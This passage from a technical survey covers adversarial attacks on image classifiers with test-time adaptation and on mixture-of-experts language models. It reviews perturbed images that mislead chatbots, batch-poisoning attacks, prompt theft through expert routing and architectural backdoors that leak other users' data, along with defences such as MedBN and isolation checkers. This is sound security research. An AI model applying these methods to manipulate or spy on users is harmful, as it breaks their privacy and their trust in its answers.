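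Text in the image makes the attack harder because the models read text well. Perturbing only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed against every model, so the researchers had to perturb the words too. Even then, the attack failed if the user asked what the article said. Attacks on images of drug packages needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Long answers can also reveal the attack. Grok wrongly warned that the painkiller Tylenol was unsafe in pregnancy, and its explanation named Roaccutane, the perturbation's target.

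### Choosing the easiest images

Zhang and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds, because an attacker can test many images privately and publish only those that work. That is fair for an attacker who can choose which pictures to use. However, the researchers selected most of their sources and targets by hand, so the rates could be too high for an attacker who must use a particular picture.

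Suya and colleagues measured how much this freedom helps in a query attack. In their "batch attack", the batch is a pool of candidate images that the attacker works through separately. For each image, their hybrid method first tries a transfer attack. If that fails, the query attack starts from the failed example, which is usually closer to success than the original image. On ImageNet, this reduced the average number of queries per targeted example from 18,797 to 14,430 with one query method.

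These averages hide large differences between images. Among the photographs that didn't transfer, the tenth that needed the fewest queries took about 1,500 each. An attacker can't know in advance which images will need few queries but can make a good guess. Suya and colleagues tried one transfer example for every image before starting any query attack, beginning with the images that had needed the fewest PGD steps on the substitutes. They then ran query attacks on the rest, starting with those whose scores were already closest to the goal. The table gives the total number of queries for a second query method, with a pool of 100 ImageNet photographs.

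| Successes wanted | Random order | Estimated easiest first | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 45,136 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 135,406 | 18,351 | 3,992 |
| 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

This method took about 30,000 queries per success on average, but an attacker who starts with the easiest images needs only about 75,000 queries for ten successes, about a quarter of what the average suggests. The first one or two successes take almost no queries.

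The ranking contributed little to the drop from 15,046 queries to 28. About three of the 100 photographs transferred directly, so trying them all once in random order would find the first success after about 25 queries. The reduction came mostly from making every one-query attempt before any that needed many queries. The ranking helped more against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where finding ten transferable examples among 1,000 images took about 20 queries with it and 101 without.

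None of this helps an attacker who needs one specific image to work, but a seller can photograph the same watch a hundred times and use whichever photo works. More queries cost more money, and a provider may also notice a long series of nearly identical images from one account.

### Would a real attacker use this?

For years, critics argued that imperceptible perturbations had little to do with security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need imperceptible changes, and found no compelling case. The usual example was a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. An attacker who only needs the model to make some error can submit ordinary photographs until it gets one wrong, and a defence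 that lowers accuracy on clean images makes this easier. The paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the small-perturbation problem from his 2014 work as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to evaluate.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found no case of a gradient-based attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They also looked at about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the others they examined used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject and needed 320 and 608 queries.

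This evidence could miss strong adversarial examples, which make a model confidently wrong and so wouldn't appear among pages that the detector was unsure about. An incident database likewise contains only what somebody noticed. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that outsiders don't have the model's gradients and can't query it, and that the features of network traffic limit what they can change. That may well be right for intrusion detection, but the authority-laundering study answers much of the objection for images, because public CLIP models supply the gradients and the attacker doesn't have to query the target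 while making the image.

The study also answers part of Gilmer and colleagues' challenge. When someone asks a chatbot about a picture, both the person and the model see it, and the attack works only if the person notices nothing wrong. The attacker has no simpler option comparable to knocking over the stop sign, since the user would notice if the picture openly showed a different product. The perturbation doesn't have to be invisible, though, because the user never sees the original image to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues called such inputs "non-suspicious" and considered them realistic. Zhang and colleagues concede that their noise can be visible at high resolution, and the 32/255 perturbation used on drug packages is well above the usual limit.

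Attackers still have easier ways to achieve some of these goals. A seller can buy fake reviews, and someone spreading a rumour can forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. A perturbed image has one clear advantage over the screenshot because anyone who doubts the answer can ask the chatbot and get the same one.

How much that advantage matters depends on whether users notice the noise, believe the answer and act on it. The study tested only models, and it didn't compare the attack with an easier deception aimed at the same goal. Zhang and colleagues say attacks like theirs may start to appear outside research, but they report no known case.

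## Malicious images in a test batch

In the attacks on image models described so far, the attacker had to alter at least part of the input that the model got wrong. Test-time adaptation exposes image classifiers to cross-sample attacks, in which the attacker uploads images that cause the model to mislabel somebody else's photograph.

### Why a classifier adapts to its batch

Classifiers lose accuracy when pictures differ from those they were trained on, for instance because of fog or a noisy camera sensor. Researchers measure this on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, versions of the standard test sets with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity. Nobody can collect labelled training pictures for every condition in advance, so adaptation relies on the unlabelled test pictures. Adaptation is mainly meant to cope with changed conditions, though some researchers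 have also tried it as a defence against adversarial examples.

The simplest method changes only the source of the statistics in the batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer turns an activation z, one of the numbers the network computes from an image, into

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights. Test-time batch normalisation replaces the stored values of μ and σ with those of the current batch.

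Suppose a network has one activation per image, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and assigns class A if z′ is positive and class B otherwise. Its stored mean is 1 and its stored standard deviation is 0.71. Four images with activations 2, 1, 1 and 0 then score about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If fog adds 3 to every activation, they become 5, 4, 4 and 3. All four are well above the stored mean, so the network puts every image in class A. Subtracting the batch's own mean of 4 instead of the stored mean restores the original scores.

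Most methods also update some weights, typically γ and β. TENT, a widely used method, takes one gradient step per batch to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more confident. Others train on the network's own predictions as if they were correct labels. Wu and colleagues tested six methods, and all of them raised accuracy, by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C. The gains disappeared when they went back to the stored statistics and updated only the weights.

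### How one image changes another's class

If an attacker controls the fourth image in the batch without fog and changes it so that its activation is 8 instead of 0, the batch mean rises from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation from 0.71 to 2.92.

| Image | Activation before | Score before | Activation after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.69 |
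| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Fourth (the attacker's) | 0 | −1.41 | 8 | +1.71 |

The first image moves from class A to class B, although nobody altered it. Any value above 4 would have been enough, because the mean then exceeds 2.

Raising an activation's mean by 2 takes a total change of 400 in a batch of 200 images, compared with 8 in a batch of four, so an attacker usually needs several images. However, a real network has many activations and normalisation layers, and small shifts in all of them can add up.

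The attacker can also influence the weight updates, because TENT's gradient step uses the malicious images along with the rest. A distorted mean affects only the current batch, but the network keeps its updated weights, so the attack can also harm people whose images arrive later.

### The distribution invading attack

Wu and colleagues' 2023 attack, the distribution invading attack, can exploit both weaknesses. As before, M′ stands for the attacker's images, V for everyone else's and B for the whole batch. If a stands for the weights that adaptation updates, the attacker's problem is to

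minimise J(a*, μ(B), σ(B)) over M′, where a* is the a that minimises the adaptation loss on B.

J is the attacker's loss on the images in V. The problem is bilevel, meaning one minimisation contains another. To judge a candidate set of images, the attacker has to work out how the network would adapt to them.

Most adaptation methods take only one small gradient step per batch, so Wu and colleagues dropped the inner problem and treated *a* as fixed. Their attacker recomputes the mean and standard deviation for each candidate batch but ignores the weight update, and so no longer has to know which adaptation method the victim uses. The attack is then ordinary PGD, with 500 steps of 1/255. The gradient runs from the victim's score through the shared statistics to the attacker's pixels. Solving the bilevel problem took about ten times as long but usually changed the success rate by less than one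 percentage point.

J depends on the attack's goal. The targeted attack on one victim and the indiscriminate attack on all of V use the two cross-sample objectives given earlier. The stealthy targeted attack uses the targeted loss plus ω times the ordinary loss on the other images in V, which keeps the predictions for those images correct.

The main experiments used batches of 200 images at medium severity, with no perturbation budget. In each targeted trial, the researchers picked a victim and a wrong label at random. The table gives the range of success rates across the six adaptation methods for each share of malicious images in the batch.

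| Dataset | 2.5% malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 26–47% | 72–94% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 58–81% | 93–99% | 100% | – |

On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images out of 200 were enough for a success rate above 92% against every method. Methods that also update weights were usually a little harder to attack than plain test-time batch normalisation. This is expected because the attack ignores those updates.

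The indiscriminate attack was less dramatic but still caused many more errors. Against plain test-time batch normalisation, making 20% of the images in a batch malicious raised the error rate on the other images from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, making 10% malicious raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%.

A targeted attack with many malicious images also tends to make other predictions wrong, which could alert the operator. On CIFAR-10-C, the stealthy version of the attack with ω = 0.1 lowered accuracy on the other benign images by only about 2 points and still succeeded in more than 75% of trials.

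The malicious images can also be hard to notice. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 32 malicious images out of 200 gave a success rate close to 100% on ImageNet-C. The researchers also disguised the attack as weather. They optimised the pattern of artificial snowflakes on clean photographs, then added these photographs to a batch of snowy pictures. With 20 such images, the attack succeeded 64% to 68% of the time against the three methods tested, and a similar attack with fog succeeded 72% to 84% of the time.

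### What the attacker has to know

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's current weights, which change after every batch if the method updates them, and can see the other users' images. They suggest that the attacker could be a malicious insider. Even an insider would have to see the rest of the batch, run the optimisation and submit the malicious images before the system processed the batch. The indiscriminate and stealthy versions of the attack also use the correct labels of the other users' images.

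Knowing the model's current weights helps the attacker but is not essential. *MedBN* tests an attacker who has only the weights from before adaptation began. The success rate against TENT was 53.7%, compared with 72.4% when the attacker knew the current weights.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, also took away the access to other users' images. Their attacker knows the initial weights, which is realistic when a service starts from a public model, and otherwise sees only the predictions for their own uploads. The attack has three parts:

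1. The attacker keeps a private copy of the network and, after each upload, trains the copy to match the predictions that came back. The copy thus roughly follows the real network as it adapts.
2. The attacker runs PGD on the copy, using their own images in place of the victims'.
3. A penalty keeps the malicious images' statistics in the network's intermediate layers close to those of the clean originals. Without it, the network processes the malicious images so differently from normal ones that what it learns from them carries over poorly.

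Su and colleagues tried two losses. One pushes the network towards uncertainty spread evenly over all the wrong labels, which produces large weight updates. The other pushes it towards confident wrong answers, with a different wrong label for each class. The table shows error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, where the network without adaptation gets 43.8% wrong. The last column gives the error rate for whichever loss did more damage.

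| Adaptation method | No attack | Distribution invading attack, without its inside knowledge | Su and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

EATA and SAR do not update the network on images with very uncertain predictions. CoTTA averages the weights over time, and ROID keeps mixing the original weights back in.

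Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That fits the results for CoTTA and ROID, but TENT under attack did much worse than the unadapted network. On ImageNet-C, however, the attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the unadapted network's 82.1%.

The experiment assumes a realistic level of attacker knowledge but allows unusually strong attacks. Half of all the images were malicious, and each pixel value could change by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. The malicious images came in separate batches, between those of other users, so they could do harm only through the updated weights. The distribution invading attack works mainly through shared statistics, so its poor results here don't show how dangerous it is when attacker and victim share a batch.

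A smaller share of malicious images may be enough against simple methods. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) scattered malicious images at random through the stream and reported that even a low share significantly degraded the adapted models, including ones that used TENT. According to Su and colleagues, that attacker needs only a substitute network trained on the same data, not the target's initial weights.

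### Errors only on images with a trigger

An operator can easily notice an attack that makes a network overuse one label, even without correct labels to check against. In May 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen therefore presented an attack meant to cause errors only on images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. Their attacker knows the initial weights but can't see other users' images, and has to get malicious images into the same batch as the victims' images.

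The attacker simulates such batches beforehand. In each round, some of the attacker's own images serve as victims and receive the trigger, others carry perturbations of up to 16/255, and the rest serve as bystanders. One loss rewards the chosen label on the victims, and another penalises any change in the predictions for the bystanders. The gradients of these two losses conflicted in 99.9% of steps. Adding the losses gave an average success rate of 38% on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, compared with 87% for the first loss alone. A rule that gives the first loss priority reached 91% and kept the distribution of predicted labels close to normal.

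The success rate across five adaptation methods and both triggers was 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the malicious images in the batch, the trigger produced the chosen label less than 4% of the time, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the errors.

This attacker must get a pattern into the victims' images, for instance by putting a sticker on an object that people photograph, but doesn't have to read the images. Placing the pattern seems easier than reading a stranger's uploads, at least for some targets.

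### Going back to stored statistics

Adapting to each image separately would avoid the risk, but Wu and colleagues note that this usually performs worse than adapting to a whole batch. They looked for ways to keep using whole batches but limit their influence.

One is to blend the stored statistics (μₛ, σₛ) with those of the batch (μ_B, σ_B):

μ = τμₛ + (1 − τ)μ_B and σ² = τσₛ² + (1 − τ)σ_B².

With τ = 1, the network does not use the batch statistics. In the example with activations 2, 1, 1 and 8, τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The first image then scores about +0.10 and narrowly stays in class A. The attacker would need an activation above 10, instead of above 4, to change the image's class.

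The drawback of blending shows in the foggy batch, whose activations were 5, 4, 4 and 3. The blended mean is only 2.2, so the network again puts every image in class A. Real corruptions seem less extreme than this. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ rose above 0.6.

Wu and colleagues also found that the attack distorts the statistics of the later layers most. Using stored statistics in the last eight normalisation layers, and blended statistics in the others, cut the success rate of 20 malicious images against a standard network by about 40%. Extending this to the last 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2%.

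A third option is to start from an adversarially trained network, whose activations are harder to change. This cut the success rate of attacks with eight malicious images on ImageNet-C by about 80%, and the robust networks still benefited from adaptation. However, attacks with 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adding blending with τ = 0.6 reduced the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images to about 20%.

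The attack on the robust networks used their actual weights, so it was aimed at the defended model. *MedBN* provides a clearer adaptive test of the two changes to the statistics, using an attacker who knew the defence. When the two changes were combined, the targeted attack succeeded 17% to 34% of the time, depending on the dataset.

### Medians instead of means

The attack in the example works because a single extreme value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes. MedBN replaces the mean of each batch with its median. For the activations 2, 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, the same as the mean, so nothing changes. When the attacker turns the 0 into 8, the two middle values are 1 and 2, so the median is 1.5. The first image's activation is still above the median, so the image stays in class A, as it would even if the attacker used 8,000 instead of 8.

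*MedBN* proves that one malicious value can move a mean by any amount, but that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. An attacker can still move the median within that range.

The spread is also unprotected, because MedBN computes σ² as the average squared distance from the median, and one extreme value can inflate an average. In the example, σ rises to 3.28, so the first image's score drops from +1.41 to +0.15. If this layer had a learned shift β of −0.5, the score would go from +0.91 to −0.35 and the image would still change class. The researchers also tried a median for the spread. It gave strong protection but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

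The table compares plain test-time batch normalisation with Wu and colleagues' two changes to the statistics and with MedBN. The first three result columns give the success rate of the targeted attack, and the last two give the error rate without an attack.

| Dataset (share malicious) | Attack success, mean | Attack success, Wu and colleagues' defences | Attack success, MedBN | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, MedBN |
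|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (20%) | 83.9% | 33.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C (20%) | 91.8% | 16.6% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C (10%) | 97.8% | 32.2% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Accuracy falls slightly on the two CIFAR sets and by about three points on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C loss is roughly a fifth of the gain from adaptation, if the baseline is Su and colleagues' 82% error for an unadapted network.

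MedBN was less effective against indiscriminate attacks on CIFAR-10-C, where the error rate was 22.3%, seven points higher than without an attack. It also weakens as the share of malicious images grows. With 80 malicious images in a batch of 200, the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% when normalisation used the mean.

These attacks ran PGD directly on the network with medians, so they targeted the defence. But PGD needs a useful gradient, and a median gives almost none, which is another case of obfuscated gradients. Raising the attacker's value from 8 to 9 leaves the median at 1.5, so the derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction for moving the median.

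The MedBN researchers also tried an adaptive attack, which adds a loss term that pulls the median of the malicious values towards that of the honest ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against TENT with MedBN, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. The extra term made the attack weaker even against the ordinary mean, where success fell from 72.4% to 31.9%. Because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, its low success rate against MedBN is poor evidence for the defence.

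Nguyen and Nguyen got around the missing gradient by computing their malicious images on the original network, which uses means, and sending them to a network with medians. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 19.2% in the table, because their victims carried a trigger, unlike those in the MedBN tests. The result is still strong evidence that images optimised to shift the means also shift the medians, and that MedBN's own tests overstated its protection.

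### Filtering and slower updates

Other defences protect the weights rather than the statistics. Su and colleagues added them one at a time to simple entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C:

| Defences in use | Error under the attack towards uncertainty | Error under the attack towards confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Ignore uncertain images | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require consistent predictions on randomly altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
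| Also average the weights over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The error rate in the last row is close to TENT's 19.7% with no attack. Averaging helps because a few malicious batches can move the weights only slightly. The attacker's private copy learned from the defended network's predictions, but Su and colleagues didn't design either loss to defeat these defences.

If filtering is the only defence, an attacker can get past it by producing images about which the network is confident, as the second row shows. When the MedBN researchers applied two such filters to batches with 20% malicious images, at least 15% of the images that passed were malicious. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious images had lower entropy than the honest ones.

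Averaging was a better defence. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded only about 13% of the time against CoTTA, which combines averaging with randomly altered copies. They then blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images so they would push the weights in a more consistent direction from one update to the next, which raised the success rate to about 41%. They hadn't optimised the attack against averaging, and an attack optimised that way could well succeed more often.

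## Language-model requests that share a batch

An image classifier's prediction for one input depends on the rest of the batch only if the classifier uses test-time adaptation or a similar method. Language-model providers routinely batch requests from different users to save money.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single request. If 32 requests share a batch, one fetch can serve them all. With continuous batching, requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so the other requests in the batch can change while the model is still generating an answer.

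According to *Vosti* (2026), a paper on reproducible serving, such choices "should change performance, not model results". Users whose requests share a batch are usually strangers, and each expects their text to stay private and their answer to depend only on that text. In most language models this holds, apart from small rounding differences, because the calculations for one request don't use the others. Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception.

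### Experts with limited room

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several separate networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token. For a token with internal representation h, the router computes one probability per expert,

G(h) = softmax(h · W),

where W is the router's weights. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer's output is

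y = the sum of G(h)ᵢ · eᵢ(h) over those k experts.

Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so it stores far more weights than it uses for any one token.

Each token's probabilities depend only on its own request, so this much is harmless. The trouble starts when many tokens go to the same expert and hold up the whole batch. To prevent this, some designs limit how many tokens each expert may process:

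capacity = γ · (tokens in the batch × k) / (number of experts).

With γ = 1, each expert has room for exactly the average load.

Suppose a batch has four requests of four tokens each, and a layer sends each token to one of four experts. With γ = 1, each expert has room for 16 / 4 = 4 tokens. If the first request sends one token to expert A, the second sends one, the third sends none and the last sends two, all four fit. The first user then rewrites their request so that two of its tokens go to A. If A accepts tokens in batch order, it is full before it reaches the last request's second token for A, and it skips that token.

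The skipped token still reaches the next layer through a connection that bypasses the experts, but without A's contribution. This often has little effect, but the model predicts the next word from the last token in the request, so skipping that token in several layers can change the answer.

### Changing another user's answer

Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this attack on Mixtral in 2024. Mixtral normally isn't vulnerable because it doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so they added a limit of 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch. The attacker wrote seven of the eight requests in the batch and changed the model's answer to the eighth after a search of 1,000 iterations.

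The average load in this set-up is 96 × 2 / 8 = 24 tokens per expert, and the limit was more than 50% above that. If all the requests were equally long, an attacker who controlled only one could add at most 12 tokens to the 21 or so that the others would normally send to an expert, and the total of about 33 would still be within the limit. The attacker therefore probably needed to control most of the batch.

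During the search, an attacker would also have to measure how each candidate text affects the victim's answer. This would require either seeing that answer, or knowing the victim's text and trying the batch on a private copy of the model. The researchers describe their setting as a toy one.

### Reading another user's prompt

In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the K tokens in the batch that have the highest probabilities for it, so every expert has the same load. Whether an expert processes a token therefore always depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used this dependence to recover a victim's text.

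Suppose the victim's prompt is a secret word, and the attacker knows it starts with "ca". An expert again has room for four tokens. The attacker fills three places with tokens that score very highly for this expert, then adds a request consisting of "ca" and a guess at the next letter, such as "t". The guess and the victim's third letter compete for the last place. The attacker sends the batch twice, once with the guess ahead of the victim's request and once behind it.

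| Score of the guess | Guess placed first | Guess placed second |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's letter | Processed | Processed |
| Lower than the victim's letter | Skipped | Skipped |
| Equal, because the letters match | Processed | Skipped |

If the guess is right, both letters follow the same text and have the same score, and the software breaks the tie by position. The attacker can detect the tie-break from the model's output for their own request, without seeing the victim's output.

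The researchers tested the attack on the first two layers of Mixtral, after replacing its router with an expert-choice one. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled letter by letter. The attack recovered 996 of them in full and took about 100 queries per letter on average. An attacker who already has a guess at the whole prompt can check it with two queries.

The attack was easier because it searched over only 27 characters, whereas Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of queries grows in proportion to the vocabulary, so a full search would take roughly 120,000 queries per token. The researchers also rounded some of the model's numbers to make exact ties more likely.

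The attack assumes an attacker who has a copy of the model and controls each request's position in the batch. The victim's prompt must also be in every batch that contains the attacker's requests, which seems unlikely in practice because most users send a prompt only once.

The attacker must also work out which experts processed the guess, in the worst case by trying every combination on the private copy. Two layers of eight experts have 2¹⁶ combinations, but Mixtral's 32 layers have 2²⁵⁶. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems, but they expect shortcuts, such as having a language model propose likely next tokens or attacking the last layer, which would remove the need to identify the experts. The two-query check already avoids that step, so it seems the more realistic threat. An attacker could use it, for instance, to confirm that someone submitted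 a particular leaked document.

### Models with a tampered structure

A malicious supplier can attack requests that share a batch without relying on a weakness in the routing. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose structure somebody has altered before deployment. A model file contains a list of operations as well as weights, and an architectural backdoor is a change to the operations. Here, the added operations do nothing until a request contains a secret trigger, then let data pass between that request and another in the batch.

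The attacker can receive the victim's answer, replace it with one of their own, or steer it. The first two only involve copying and work whenever the trigger is present. Steering is less certain, so the researchers tested it on three small language models. With the best choice of layer, the models repeated the user's prompt in at least 88% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% normally. The researchers could also make all three models refuse every request, though they counted any answer containing the word "sorry" as a refusal.

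The attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person. The researchers think the most likely route for the attack is a converted or fine-tuned copy of a popular model on a public site such as Hugging Face.

A supplier could also misuse the capacity limit. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes an attack on mixture-of-experts image models in which the supplier recommends a low capacity setting. The limit has no effect under the conditions of an audit, so experts skip no tokens during testing, and the harmful behaviour appears only in deployment.

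### Proving that requests stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that searches the list of operations for any path between users. It numbers the users and tracks whose data could have influenced each value. To save memory, it stores only the lowest and highest user number for each value. A value that depends on user 3 alone carries (3, 3), and one that depends on users 3 and 5 carries (3, 5). The model passes if every output carries only the number of the user who will receive it. A batch mean of the kind used in test-time adaptation would carry (1, 200) in a batch of 200 and fail.

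The proof is stronger than testing, because no test can try every possible trigger. But it applies only to the input sizes checked, so an operator has to repeat it for every size in use. It also assumes that the server handles requests correctly, and it does not cover information that leaks through timing.

The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269, and reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. The checker doesn't yet support every operation, and it can't handle models in which the size of the data depends on its content.

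None of the 269 leaks seems to have been deliberate. All of them came from dynamic quantisation, which speeds up a model by rounding its values to 256 levels between the smallest and largest value in the batch. If those are 0 and 10, the levels are about 0.04 apart. If another user's request contains a value of 100, the levels are about 0.39 apart for every request in the batch. The researchers consider this hard to exploit, but it means requests can interfere with each other even in models without experts.

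### Rounding differences in ordinary serving

Batch size can change an answer even when the model has no such path between users. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPU programs split long sums differently for different batch sizes, as *CoRun* (2026) explains, so the same request can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can decide which comes next, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

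Thinking Machines measured the effect in a September 2025 blog post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

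These differences depend on the number of requests in the batch, not their content. An attacker could change the batch size by sending more requests, but would have little control over the result and would learn nothing about anyone's prompt.

The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, a GPU program that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, they increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42, but better engineering has since reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving with minimal overhead. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation of a widely used serving program, describes them as an optional mode still in beta.

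Fixing the order of floating-point additions doesn't prevent an expert from reaching its capacity, but it does make interference between requests easier to detect. An operator can send the same request alongside different requests and treat any difference in its output as a fault.

### Which systems are exposed

Both demonstrations required changes to Mixtral's routing. For the open language models discussed here, it therefore seems too strong to say, as Küchler and colleagues do, that some widely used mixture-of-experts designs already break the separation between users. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model skips no tokens in training or in use. Outsiders usually can't check how closed commercial models route tokens.

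| Routing | Can other requests change the answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, with no limit | No, apart from rounding | Mixtral as released, DeepSeek-V3 |
| The token's identity alone determines the expert | No, apart from rounding | Some early layers of DeepSeek-V4 |
| Each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, up to a limit for the whole batch | Yes | Mixtral as modified by Hayes and colleagues |
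| Each expert processes the highest-scoring tokens in the batch | Yes, and it can reveal a prompt | Mixtral as modified by Yona and colleagues |

Removing the limit lets one user slow down the others. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent prompts that repeat a single token, which the router keeps sending to the same few experts. When those experts are on one GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. On clusters of eight GPUs, the time before an answer began rose by between 20% and 148%. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) reports that a supplier can build in a similar weakness by altering only the router's weights.

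Providers therefore have a reason to bring back capacity limits on experts. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes such limits to speed up serving, and one rule it considers skips later tokens once earlier ones have filled an expert. Applying that rule to a batch from several users would recreate the conditions for the attack by Hayes and colleagues.

A provider could avoid this by giving each request its own share of every expert's capacity, so that users can crowd out only their own tokens. This would keep different users' data independent within a batch, as Yona and colleagues mainly recommend, but it would waste any capacity that a request leaves unused. They also suggest randomising the batch order or the capacity, which would disrupt their attack because it needs precise control. However, one user's tokens could still displace another's.

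A server can mix up requests even if the model it runs keeps them separate. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, found by sending them many overlapping valid requests. The developers have confirmed ten, seven of which involved corrupted data or broken isolation between requests. In one case, the server reused stored intermediate results from another request, and the model's confident answer to the victim contained a value from that request. These are programming errors that developers can fix without changing the model. Exploiting them requires much less of an attacker than the routing attacks do, since any customer can send valid requests.

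Zhao and colleagues found these faults in their own tests, and the researchers who used routing and backdoor attacks to target other users' answers and prompts also ran them on their own copies of models. None of these researchers report an attack on a deployed service. Such an attack might be hard to notice, because a wrong answer caused by a crowded expert would look to the user like an ordinary mistake.

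## Defences that examine many inputs at once

When inputs share a batch, an attacker can use some of them to worsen the model's results on others, but a defender can also compare the inputs to detect an attack. An image that looks ordinary alone may look suspicious beside the others in a batch of fifty, or when it is the latest of a thousand near-copies.

Suppose a detector computes one number per image, and this number averages 0 for normal images and 0.5 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the defender accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the detector catches a single adversarial image about 13% of the time. The average over 50 images has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so the detector catches a batch of 50 adversarial images 97% of the time.

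If only ten of the 50 images are adversarial, the average moves by 0.1 and the detection rate drops to about 17%. The defender would need 1,250 images with the same mixture to get back to 97%.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Images don't come with one convenient number, so the defender needs a way to compare whole sets. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. For a set X of n normal inputs and a set Y of m new ones, it is

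MMD(X, Y) = max over f in F of [(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ)].

Each f turns an input into a number, and the formula picks the f in the family F whose averages on the two sets differ most. For the usual choice of F, this simplifies to

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

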